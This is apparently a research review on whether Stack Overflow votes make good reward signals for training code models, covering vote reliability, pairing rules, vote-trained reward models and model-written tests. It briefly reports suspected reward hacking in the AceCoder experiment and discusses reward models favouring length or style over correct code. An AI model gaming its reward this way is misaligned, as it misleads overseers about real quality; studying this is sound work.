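None of this measures whether the answers worked. If an asker wants a connection error to disappear, code that disables certificate checks does that, and it would also pass a unit test that only checks the connection. Voters could be very good at recognising code that does the task and still miss its security problems.

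### Library misuse, old answers and untidy code

Misusing a library comes closer to failing the task. For example, a snippet that opens a file without handling the case where the file doesn't exist could work for the asker but crash for someone else. Chuniversiteit's *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?* summarises a study that looked for such problems with a tool called ExampleCheck. The researchers analysed 380,000 GitHub projects to learn how programmers normally use 100 popular Java methods, including which checks they make first and what they clean up afterwards. They found 245 patterns, kept 180 after reviewing them, and compared those with code in Stack Overflow answers.

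ExampleCheck flagged possible misuse in 31% of the posts. The researchers inspected 400 posts and judged about three quarters of the reports correct, which would put the real figure nearer 23%. Most of the flagged problems could cause a crash. Highly voted posts weren't necessarily more reliable, perhaps because voters like short examples, which leave out error handling. But a departure from common practice on GitHub is not always a bug, and an asker who wanted to see how one method works may not have needed the missing checks.

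An answer's code can also become outdated after people have voted for it. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found 52,177 possibly obsolete answers by searching comments for words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". A manual check suggested that about 75% of them were obsolete. The usual causes were changes to a library or to the programming language.

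More than half of the complaints (58.4%) came within 24 hours of the answer, so many answers were probably already out of date when posted, and age alone is a poor filter. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the flagged answers. In a sample that the researchers confirmed by hand to be obsolete, users had updated only 20.5% of the answers. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the votes on obsolete and current answers, but an answer keeps the votes it earned while its code still worked. About 64% of the confirmed answers still worked with older software, so whether such an answer is wrong depends on the reader's version.

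The most useful figures on general code quality come from *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (Licorish, Woodford and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three static checkers, similar to Pylint, on Java snippets from answers posted between 2014 and 2016. They counted violations of rules on reliability, readability, performance and security, then compared the counts with votes across 50,717 snippets. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

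| Compared with answer score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whether the asker accepted the answer | 0.34 |
| Readability violations | −0.13 |
| Reliability violations | −0.09 |
| Performance violations | 0.03 |
| Security violations | −0.01 |

Answers with higher scores had slightly fewer readability and reliability problems. Code length may explain most of this weak link, since longer snippets had far more readability violations (a correlation of 0.79) and slightly lower scores (−0.10). In a regression that included code length and several other factors, the coefficient for answer score was close to zero. Whether an answer was accepted had almost no correlation with any type of violation. These results suggest that votes are a poor measure of tidy code, although linters and programmers often disagree about what is readable.

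### Presentation, acceptance and position

Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, tested whether code comments might lead people to prefer an answer that works no better than the others. They built imitation Stack Overflow pages with three Python questions and three answers to each. The answers to a question used different code but gave the same or very similar results. The researchers gave the code no comments, short comments at the ends of lines, or longer blocks of comments above it. They shuffled the answers and showed about half of the visitors scores of 10, 3 and 0 from top to bottom.

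The 91 participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

| Comments in the code | Novices | Experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07 | 4.39 |
| At the ends of lines | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| In blocks above the code | 5.60 | 5.48 |

Novices rated code with block comments about one and a half points higher, and experienced programmers rated it one point higher. A unit test would give every version the same result. The preference is reasonable, because people trying to learn from code benefit from an explanation. But it could be a poor target for a model that writes code into a large project, where a comment on every line would get in the way.

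Neither an answer's position nor its displayed score had a significant effect on the ratings, which is mild evidence against the idea that readers copy earlier voters. But the researchers told participants to read all the answers, and there were only three. On the real site, answers usually appear in descending order of score, so a reader may find a solution near the top and never reach the others. An answer with an early lead can therefore get more readers and votes even if nobody looks at the score.

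Acceptance seems to attract votes too. Figl and colleagues describe earlier research in which the community voted for an answer after the asker accepted it, over alternatives whose scores had been similar or higher. The correlation of 0.34 between acceptance and score in the Java data therefore has at least two explanations. Askers and voters may independently recognise the same good answers, or voters may follow the asker.

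Askers may base their judgment on running the code. In their study of obsolete answers, Zhang and colleagues found that askers were more likely than other users to support a complaint with a runtime error. They suggest that askers have more opportunity to try the proposed code. Acceptance may therefore reflect a little execution feedback, but only from one person running the code on one machine with whatever input they had.

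### What happens when researchers run the snippets?

To find out how well votes measure functional correctness, one could run the answers on tests for each question and compare the results with the votes. None of the studies above did this. Yang, Hussain and Lopes came closest in *From Query to Usable Code* (2016). They extracted about three million snippets from accepted answers in four languages and checked whether each could be parsed, then compiled the C# and Java snippets and ran the JavaScript and Python ones.

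| Language | Parsed | Compiled or ran |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 76.2% | 25.6% |
| JavaScript | 65.9% | 20.0% |
| Java | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| C# | 16.0% | 0.1% |

These numbers are a very poor measure of whether the answers were good. People on Stack Overflow usually post fragments, and the most common runtime error in Python was a name that the snippet didn't define. A correct two-line answer fails this check if it uses a variable from the question. Java and C# snippets do especially badly because code in those languages has to sit inside a larger structure that most answers leave out.

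Snippets that ran without an error often didn't fully answer the question. Yang and colleagues checked 50 Python snippets that ran and found that only 16% gave a correct and complete answer, largely because many were a single word. The figure was 44% in a second sample that excluded single-word snippets, and 66% in a third limited to snippets of more than one line. Most of the others in that third sample were correct but incomplete.

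The researchers recorded each accepted answer's votes during these checks but didn't report whether answers with more votes worked more often. They also looked at the top Google results for 100 highly voted questions and found that 30.8% of the accepted snippets ranked first ran, compared with 25.6% of all Python snippets. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that votes track working code, since the votes were for the questions and Google ranked the results.

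The relationship between votes and functional correctness remains largely unmeasured. There probably is one, since the site tells users to downvote wrong information and some of them try the code. To measure it, someone would have to complete the fragments and write tests for what each asker wanted before running the snippets.

### Turning a vote count into a score

Developers who train on votes have to decide how much difference each extra vote should make. Going from one vote to four probably says more about an answer than going from 101 to 104. Askell and colleagues, who also trained the preference model on test results from the first section, dealt with this by using a logarithm:

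score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

If the vote total is negative, the score is −1. Their description says "upvotes", but a number of upvotes can't be negative, so the formula must use net votes. Before the bonus for acceptance, it gives the following scores:

| Net votes | Score |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 2 |
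| 5–10 | 3 |
| 11–21 | 4 |
| 22–44 | 5 |
| 45–89 | 6 |

An accepted answer with 5 votes gets the same score as an unaccepted answer with 14. For the accepted answer, log₂(6) is about 2.58, which rounds to 3, and the bonus for acceptance makes it 4. For the other, log₂(15) is about 3.91, which rounds to 4 without the bonus.

The bonus can also rank an answer above one with more votes. An accepted answer with 11 votes scores 5, while an answer with 21 votes that the asker didn't accept scores 4. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. That is a lot of weight for one person's opinion, especially if acceptance has already brought the answer extra votes, but the asker is the person most likely to have tried the code on the actual problem.

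Because of rounding, answers with 4 and 5 votes get different scores, while answers with 5 and 10 votes get the same score.

### From scores to preference pairs

Askell and colleagues used the score only to decide which of two answers was better. They drew two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair, so the tied answers in the example would never be paired. They made 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing from sites across the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. They then trained a preference model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

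That loss does not depend on how far apart the two scores are. A pair of answers with scores of 4 and 3 has the same label as a pair with scores of 8 and −1, and the model may learn to give the two answers in either pair similar or very different rewards, depending on its other training data. The reward it gives a program is therefore not a forecast of how many votes the program would get.

Askell and colleagues added another step, called binarisation. They replaced each pair of answers with two new pairs, one for each answer. Each new pair contains the same answer twice, once marked "good" and once marked "bad", and the model should prefer the "good" version of the better answer and the "bad" version of the worse one. The model therefore has to judge each answer separately instead of ranking one above the other. They found that this training usually transferred better to other preference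 tasks, perhaps because the model had less of a fixed ranking to unlearn.

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues labelled pairs by net votes alone, so in the example above the answer with 14 votes would rank above the accepted one with 5. This keeps more of the available comparisons, but it also labels an answer with 104 votes as preferred over one with 103.

A developer can reduce that noise by requiring a minimum margin, but a fixed margin isn't ideal because the same lead is weaker evidence when the totals are larger. If votes arrive independently and are all upvotes, the standard deviation of the difference between two totals is roughly the square root of their sum. A lead of 4 votes to 1 is then 3 / √5, or about 1.3 standard deviations, while a lead of 103 to 100 is only 0.2. The lead of 14 to 5 that disappears under the log score is about 2.1, which is fairly strong evidence of a preference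 by this measure. Real votes influence one another, so all of these leads are less certain than the calculation suggests.

Using a ratio instead of a difference avoids part of the problem, and taking the logarithm has a similar effect. But requiring a large margin selects questions with many visitors, which tend to be about popular languages and beginners' problems, and leaves out specialised questions where a lead of two votes might come from two experts.

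### Controlling for time

Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the distortions that affect the security studies, because both answers have the same topic and, while both are online, the same people visit the page. Those studies compared averages over answers to many different questions, so a developer can't use them to work out how often a vote-based pair would label insecure code as better.

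Pairing answers within a question doesn't remove the advantage of being posted earlier. If two equally good answers each gain two votes a year, one posted in 2012 will have 16 votes by 2020, and one posted in 2016 will have 8. Their log scores are 4 and 3, so either method labels the older answer as better, even though voters had no preference between them.

Stanford researchers controlled for this in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit comments, by keeping a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the newer one. A newer comment has had less time to collect votes, so if it is ahead, readers probably did prefer it. An older comment's lead might come from either quality or extra time, so the researchers left those pairs out. A later version, SHP-2, added data from Stack Exchange.

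The next table applies the different rules to four invented pairs of answers. In each pair, the older answer comes first.

| Older answer | Newer answer | Net votes | Log score | Net votes with time control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 votes | 5 votes, accepted | Older wins | Tie, no pair | No pair |
| 21 votes | 11 votes, accepted | Older wins | Newer wins | No pair |
| 5 votes | 10 votes | Newer wins | Tie, no pair | Newer wins |
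| 4 votes | 5 votes | Newer wins | Newer wins | Newer wins |

The second row matters most because, with the same votes and accepted mark, one rule would train the model to prefer the first answer, another would train it to prefer the second, and the last would leave the pair out. When two teams report different results from training on "Stack Overflow votes", the pairing rule may be part of the reason.

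Time control introduces its own bias, because it discards every question where the first answer was the best and overrepresents cases where a later writer improved on earlier answers. This might be useful for code, since a later answer that overtakes an old one in votes may use a newer library or fix a known bug. Chen and colleagues describe a question about encrypting text where, in 2011, the asker accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013. If the newer answer overtook the old one, the control would keep the pair. Otherwise it would drop the pair, which is still better than training the model to prefer DES.

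The control also doesn't record which version of an answer people voted for. Jallow and Bugiel describe a C or C++ snippet from January 2013 in which earlier researchers had found three security weaknesses. By July 2020, someone had fixed two of them. The answer keeps a single vote total across edits, so that total still includes votes from people who saw the original code. A dataset that combines the current text with the current total therefore counts upvotes for the original code as upvotes for the edited code. In other cases, it may count downvotes for a mistake that the code no longer contains.

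A more precise method would use the dates in Stack Overflow's public vote records to count only votes cast after both answers were online and after the last major edit. This would remove the older answer's head start without discarding every pair in which it leads. It wouldn't correct for the better position on the page that an early lead can bring, and it would leave many answers with few votes.

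### How much new vote data is there?

Stack Overflow had more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers in 2025, according to Figl and colleagues. Most of these posts are old. In the sample of Java security answers that Chen and colleagues studied, the number of new answers peaked in 2014 and was falling by 2015, long before programmers could ask chatbots for help.

Counts from Stack Overflow's public database that circulated in early 2026 show around 4,000 new questions in December 2025, down from roughly 200,000 a month at the peak in the mid-2010s. Figl and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that questions had fallen by only 2.6% since the release of ChatGPT, which is now badly out of date.

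None of the studies here counts the votes cast in 2025 or 2026, but the number of questions gives a rough limit on new preference pairs. At 4,000 questions a month and one pair per question, Stack Overflow could supply at most 48,000 new pairs a year, less than 1% of the 5.8 million that Askell and colleagues collected from the whole network. The real number would be lower because many questions don't get two answers with different scores. New votes on old answers help correct existing rankings, but they provide few comparisons of code for newer libraries and language features.

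## Do models trained on votes get better at code?

Few new votes are arriving, but there are millions of old ones, and several teams have trained models on them. None of them reported whether a policy trained on votes writes more programs that pass their tests. Some checked whether a reward model could pick the correct one of two programs, while others had a language model grade a policy's answers or compared those answers with popular human ones. The best of this work suggests that a large reward model learns something about correct code from votes, but that votes help much less when the model also has plenty of other preference labels.

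### Vote training tested on summaries and ethics

Askell and colleagues had almost everything they needed to test whether votes help with code, including millions of vote pairs from Stack Exchange and about 500,000 Python functions with tests. However, they reported no experiment that used both.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" used votes in an intermediate stage of training. The model first learned to predict text, then trained on millions of public preferences, and finally on a small set of labels for a particular task. In the main mixture, about 70% of the public preferences came from Stack Exchange, and the rest came from Reddit votes and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. The final tasks were ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and answering questions about ethics.

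The extra training stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters, and it helped more when they had only 500 labelled pairs for the final task than when they had 5,000. The gain is somewhat surprising, since answers to technical questions have little in common with summaries or moral judgments.

This gain came from training the model both to score pairs of texts by human preference and to predict the preferred text. Training only on the preferences usually left the model worse than if it had skipped the stage, and training only on the preferred text made little difference. The researchers suspect that a model trained on preferences alone picks up shallow cues such as length.

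In their code experiment, the researchers used test results instead of votes as labels. They chose functions whose tests ran at least half of the lines, and models of up to 13 billion parameters each wrote eight new versions from the function's first line and description. The researchers then had the preference model and a model that only imitated correct code each rank 100 new programs per function to compare the two. The preference model ranked programs by its score, and the imitation model ranked them by the average log-probability it gave their tokens.

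Askell and colleagues suggest that the preference model did no better than imitation because their models had already been trained on millions of Python files, so programs to which the model assigned a higher probability were also more likely to work. They found the same pattern on most tasks with right and wrong answers. Preference training clearly beat imitation only where quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. If that pattern carries over to votes on code, votes should be more useful for judging how well a program is written than whether it works, but the team did not test this.

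### Reinforcement learning without any code

In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) used Stack Overflow scores for reinforcement learning, but they removed every question and answer that contained a code block because they knew of no established way to measure the quality of generated code. This left 6,946 training entries about using Python libraries, with answers written entirely in prose. They trained GPT Neo 125M, which is tiny by current standards.

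The researchers built two reward models. One predicted a score derived from an answer's votes, and the other learned from pairs of answers. Many questions had only one usable answer, so the researchers had their policy write 6,872 more, which they treated as bad answers. They had only 1,804 comparisons between human answers, so if each generated answer formed one pair, about four in five pairs compared a person's answer with one from a very weak model. The pairwise model reached 95% accuracy in validation, but much of that may come from spotting the machine-written answers, so it is weak evidence that the model learned what voters like.

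Reinforcement learning with the pairwise reward model did not converge, and the policy began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. Training with the other reward model was stable and the average reward rose from 0.126 to 0.187, but the policy's answers became barely more similar to the human ones. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning, rose from 0.948 to 0.949, while ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, fell from 0.190 to 0.188.

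The researchers also marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and used the marks to check how well each automatic metric ranked the answers. They didn't report how many useful answers each model gave, so readers can't tell from these marks whether training helped.

### Training models to resemble popular answers

In *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) kept the code in their training data. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and collected 270,716 Python questions with at least two answers each. Their method, ALMupQA, first trains the model to imitate accepted answers, then trains it to rank all the answers to a question using three scores: each answer's votes, the gap between its votes and the accepted answer's, and another language model's assessment of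 its text. When the finished model answers a question, its prompt also includes a similar question with an answer.

In the main results, BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with a reference answer, rose from 11.86 to 22.86. The combined measure of CodeBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for code, rose from 47.05 to 63.53. But GPT-4 scored only 13.04 on BLEU for the same questions, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4 was much worse at Python than a 7-billion-parameter model. BLEU gives higher scores to answers worded like those on Stack Overflow, and ALMupQA had trained on thousands of them. When GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, ALMupQA averaged 7.54 and the original Code Llama 7.43.

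*Multi-perspective Preference Alignment of LLMs for Programming-Community Question Answering* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is the published version and has the same results under a new name for the method. It also includes an example of why running the code matters. A user wanted pip, Python's package installer, to reinstall the current version of a package. Code Llama suggested the option `--force-reinstall`, which does that. The vote-trained model suggested `--upgrade`, which does nothing if the package is already up to date, and `--upgrade-strategy=latest`, which isn't a valid setting. GPT-4 gave Code Llama 8 out of 10 and the vote-trained model 10, but anyone who ran the commands would have ranked Code Llama's answer higher.

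The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of votes by removing the vote score from the ranking stage. CodeBERTScore fell from 63.53 to 49.87, which would make votes extremely important, but removing the whole ranking stage, votes included, lowered it only to 53.85. The last three figures in the result without votes (78.06, 53.79 and 49.87) are also identical to those reported for GPT-NeoX, an unrelated 20-billion-parameter model. This looks like a copying error, and it appears in both versions of the paper, so the experiment is not reliable evidence of how much the votes contributed.

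*Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a much larger dataset, StaCoCoQA. It has almost 10 million entries, although the largest training sample contained only 64,000. The paper's method ranks answers by combining their similarity to the question with their popularity, discounting votes that an answer collected simply by being old.

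The evaluation used a new metric called PrefHit and a test set of 276 questions. For each question, a program finds the human answer most similar to the model's answer. The model scores a hit if that human answer is also the top-ranked one.

| Llama 2 7B | Hits | PrefHit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 20.3% |
| After imitation | 67 | 24.3% |
| After DPO | 69 | 25.0% |
| After the new method | 101 | 36.6% |

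When the researchers removed popularity from the ranking, PrefHit fell from 34.8% to 29.4%, while BLEU barely changed (17.4 to 16.6). Votes therefore seem to steer the policy towards popular answers. But PrefHit could still count a program as a hit if it copies the top answer with one wrong argument, and could count a correct program as a miss if it takes a different approach. The researchers say they did not evaluate factual correctness, and neither they nor the ALMupQA team ran the generated code.

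### Can a vote-trained model recognise correct code?

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness. They gave their reward models pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and checked which got the higher score. A reward model that could not detect correctness would score the correct program higher about half the time, unless the correct programs also differed in some other way, such as length.

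They first compared sources of votes by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They also trained separate models on parts of Stack Exchange. The table shows how often the models agreed with the labels in three kinds of test. The "checkable answers" column averages five sets of questions, only one of which is about code. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

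| Source of votes | Arena votes | Checkable answers | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3% | 63.0% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |

Stack Exchange was clearly the best of the three sites, but its votes on programming answers were no more useful than its votes on mathematics answers. These averages suggest that a reward model mostly learns general features of a good technical answer, such as whether it is complete and addresses the question, though they could hide an advantage on code.

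The size of the lead in votes also made little difference. On checkable answers, a model trained on pairs only one or two votes apart scored 59.4%, compared with 60.5% for one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the closer pairs did better, scoring 75.2% compared with 71.1%. Requiring a larger margin didn't clearly help, even though there are good statistical reasons to distrust a lead of one vote.

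Wang and colleagues then used all the Stack Exchange pairs they could collect, about 15 million, to train models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They counted acceptance as one extra upvote, which can change a label only when two answers have nearly equal votes. They tested the models on code from two benchmarks, MBPP-Plus and the harder HumanEvalPack.

The smallest model did not learn to recognise correct programs on either benchmark. With more training data, the 7B model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus but got worse on HumanEvalPack, while the 72B model improved on both. These results are Bradley–Terry losses, which rise when a model scores the wrong program higher relative to the correct one. So the 7B model's higher loss on HumanEvalPack doesn't necessarily mean that it scored the wrong program above the correct one more often.

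A likely explanation is that a model must already be able to analyze code before it can learn from votes which code is better. Suppose voters prefer an answer because it handles an empty list correctly. A large model may detect this and learn to reward it, while a smaller one may detect only that the preferred answer is longer or has more explanation, and learn to reward that instead.

Some of the votes also taught the models to prefer wrong answers. Wang and colleagues scored the pairs with an existing reward model, then trained a new model only on pairs where the existing one strongly disagreed with the voters. The new model preferred the correct answer just 35% of the time on checkable questions, well below chance. The researchers argue that developers should keep such pairs in the data because the disagreements reflect real human preferences. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but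 harder to defend when one answer is wrong. Still, these pairs are not the main problem, since removing the ones on which the existing model disagreed with voters raised accuracy on checkable questions only from 62.1% to 64.1%.

### What votes add to other preference labels

Developers can also take a vote-trained model and train it further on preferences from other sources. Wang and colleagues tried this with three preference datasets of very different sizes. The smallest, HelpSteer2, contains judgments by trained annotators. The table shows accuracy at picking the correct program without and with vote training.

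| Later training data | 7B, MBPP-Plus | 7B, HumanEvalPack | 72B, MBPP-Plus | 72B, HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 72.24 → 73.55 | 57.68 → 60.96 | 70.50 → 78.76 | 60.75 → 69.30 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 69.77 → 73.55 | 59.21 → 62.94 | 75.02 → 79.46 | 67.32 → 70.18 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 75.06 → 76.83 | 65.35 → 67.76 | 82.28 → 82.39 | 72.15 → 73.46 |

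Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that the vote-trained starting point helps. Vote training raised the 72B model's accuracy by more than eight points on each benchmark with the smallest dataset, but by only 0.11 points on MBPP-Plus and 1.31 on HumanEvalPack with the largest. The model also did better with the largest dataset and no vote training than with the smallest dataset and vote training, scoring 82.28% against 78.76% on MBPP-Plus. Votes seem most useful as a substitute for labels that a developer can't afford to collect.

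It is less certain that the votes caused the improvement, because the vote-trained models were also trained on about 30 billion extra tokens of Stack Exchange text. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training another model on the same text without the vote labels. Askell and colleagues did include a text-only comparison, which gave almost no benefit, but their final tasks didn't involve code. Training on millions of technical answers might help a model judge programs even without the vote labels.

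The two studies also differ on how to train on votes. Askell and colleagues found that preference labels helped only when the model also learned to predict the preferred text. Wang and colleagues saw broad gains from the preference loss alone. They had more data and a larger model, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

Even in the best result in the table, the reward model is wrong on almost 18% of the MBPP-Plus pairs. Running the tests that separated the correct programs from the incorrect ones would label every pair correctly. The reward model may still be useful when there are no tests, but it is a poor replacement for tests that already exist.

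### How much of this is a preference for length?

Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get more votes, perhaps because people put more work into them. A reward model can therefore use length, rather than content, to predict which answer voters preferred. Wang and colleagues looked for this in their validation pairs. Very early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one.

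A model that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one was already using other information. But its choices followed length more closely than the voters' did. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and slowly improved on the second. The bias was also weaker in larger models. When the researchers used their reward models to choose the best of 256 answers to general prompts, models with more training chose shorter answers on average, and the 72B model chose shorter answers than the 7B model.

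This makes code benchmarks harder to interpret, because a model can seem to have become better at recognising correct programs when it only gives long ones lower scores than before. Wang and colleagues found an example in MBPP-Plus, a test set of programs written by four language models. For one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, the shorter program was usually the correct one (a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness). For the other three, the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.05. The researchers removed Claude 3 Haiku's programs from the test.

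The accuracies in the table above are adjusted for style. The adjustment fits the test labels using the reward model's score together with the answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, so a reward model's accuracy doesn't fall just because its formatting preferences differ from those in the labels. The results are similar without the adjustment. Vote training raised the 72B model's MBPP-Plus accuracy from 70.19% to 77.45% with the smallest dataset and from 81.00% to 81.85% with the largest. A preference for long or heavily formatted answers therefore can't explain most of the gain.

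In one of the researchers' examples, a vote-trained model ranked two scripts in the opposite order from an arena voter. A user had asked for a short browser script that would copy a link's text when the user pointed at it and pressed Alt+C. The voter chose a short script that could not find the link because it used an invalid selector, and rejected a longer one that worked. The model scored the broken script −0.66 and the working one 1.42. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means an 89% chance that the working script is better. The example is encouraging, but the researchers picked it themselves, and a preference for longer answers would have produced the same ranking.

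Training the models on more community votes did not improve their agreement with arena votes, or with ratings by trained annotators or GPT-4. On all three, the loss soon levelled off or began to rise. Differences in style explain part of this for the arena votes and GPT-4's ratings, but adjusting for style hardly changed the results for the trained annotators. Training on Stack Exchange votes is therefore not a good low-cost way to predict what arena visitors or paid annotators will prefer.

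### Reinforcement learning from a vote-trained reward model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. They trained two 72B reward models on the same private preference data, one starting from the vote-trained model and one without vote training. They used each to train QwQ-32B with GRPO and compared the resulting policies on five of their own benchmarks.

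| Benchmark | Without vote training | With vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| Code | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| Open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| Creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| Following instructions | 61.19 | 66.22 |

Code improved the most, by almost eight points. This is the strongest result in favour of votes, but it doesn't show that the policy wrote more correct programs. The researchers modelled these benchmarks on Arena Hard, a public benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. The Arena Hard judge first writes its own answer, then checks two others for mistakes and compares how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It does not run any code. A judge like this may well detect an obvious bug, but it could also give a higher score to a program that is shorter or better explained.

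The judge's preference for concise answers may have helped. Wang and colleagues point out that vote training had also moved their reward models toward concise answers. Some of the eight points could therefore come from a change in style, and without test results there is no way to tell how many. Wang and colleagues also don't report QwQ-32B's scores before reinforcement learning, so the table shows only the difference between the two reward models.

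Wang and colleagues do not present votes as a replacement for tests. They write that rule-based rewards already work well for mathematics and coding, and that reward models are still essential where nobody can write an accurate rule.

None of the experiments described here trained the same base model on votes and on test results under matched conditions. The results can't be compared across studies either, because the teams that trained on votes didn't report how many of their policies' programs were correct. In *PLUM*, training on preference pairs labelled by tests raised HumanEval scores, but there is no corresponding result for pairs labelled by votes.

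## What can be rewarded when there are no usable tests?

When good tests exist, running them is a better check on a program than any of the vote-trained reward models above. But many requests to coding models come without tests, or with tests that check too little to be trusted.

### Where tests run out

Code often lacks usable tests because it has outside dependencies. A function that queries a company's database can't run in a sandbox until someone installs the right libraries and sets up a stand-in for the database. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) argues that training on test results therefore favours self-contained code, which is rare in real projects. Languages such as Rust, Go and Swift make testing harder because they compile whole modules together, so a harness can't compile one function without the code around it. More engineering work can partly solve the problem, though.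 The developers of GLM-5 built test environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages.

Other tasks have no result that a program can easily check. A test can click a button on a web page and confirm that a menu opens, but it can't easily measure whether the page looks cluttered. Explanations and design advice are harder still to check, because there may be no program to run. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own coding agent, Composer. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), users also ask the agent to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs.

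Many requests also leave open what the program should do. In an internal benchmark Cursor built from its engineers' own sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long, while the medians in the public benchmarks it used for comparison range from 1,185 to 3,055. Yet the median change in Cursor's tasks is 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two of the public benchmarks. A short request for a large change can have several good solutions, and a test written for one of them may reject the others.

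In one of Cursor's examples, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool, which leaves an old error in place between attempts. A useful test would have to reproduce that fault, so someone would need to find the cause before writing the test.

No single substitute for tests works in every case. A model can write the missing tests for a self-contained function, but not a fair test for a request whose author hasn't decided what they want.

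### Letting a model write the tests

In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of tests without human test writers. They took about 124,000 entries from existing collections of Python code and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into a clear question. The same model then wrote around 20 tests per question, predicting what a correct program should return.

Many of those expected results were wrong. To remove them, the researchers had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a program for each question. They deleted every test that the program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. That left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests, or about 16 per question.

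A test survives this filter if two models agree on the answer, but both can be wrong. Suppose the task is again to remove duplicates from a list while keeping the order, and the stronger model writes `list(set(xs))`. The filter would delete the correct test on `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, which that program fails, and keep the one on `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, which it happens to pass. The remaining tests would accept the mistake that the deleted test catches. Paul and colleagues criticise this kind of agreement between models as circular.

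Zeng and colleagues used the tests both as an all-or-nothing reward and to train a reward model that scores programs without running them. They trained the model on about 300,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred program passed more than 80% of the tests and led the rejected one by more than 40 percentage points. The rejected program had to pass at least one test, because programs that passed none often had only a small syntax error or a missing package.

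The reward model was good at choosing among finished programs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 40.9% across the benchmarks when it gave its single most likely answer. When the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked one of 64 attempts, the average rose to 49.3%. Always picking a correct program when there was one would have given 72.3%, so the reward model still missed many correct programs. The stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct improved less, from 55.2% to 57.8%. Filtering the tests used to train the reward model also helped, raising the average from 45.2% to 47.7% with 16 attempts from the Llama model.

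Reinforcement learning gave more mixed results. The table shows each starting model's average benchmark score before training and after training with either reward.

| Starting model | Before | Reward model | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

Both rewards come from the same machine-written tests, so comparing them is useful. The test reward did better in two of the three cases, most clearly for the base model, which had learned only to predict text. With the reward model, the base model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 28.7% to 25.7%, and Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking.

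With the test reward, the base model gained almost eight points in only 80 training steps. Much of that gain probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had, since its instruction-tuned version scores 55.2% without this training.

### More tests, and different mistakes

If individual machine-written tests are unreliable, a developer can try using more of them. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests efficiently. Its training data came from a larger model, which wrote tests for problems with known solutions. The researchers kept only the tests that the known solution passed and that rejected wrong programs from a weaker model. They also removed tasks that don't suit unit tests, such as those involving randomness, so CodeRM-8B doesn't help with those tasks.

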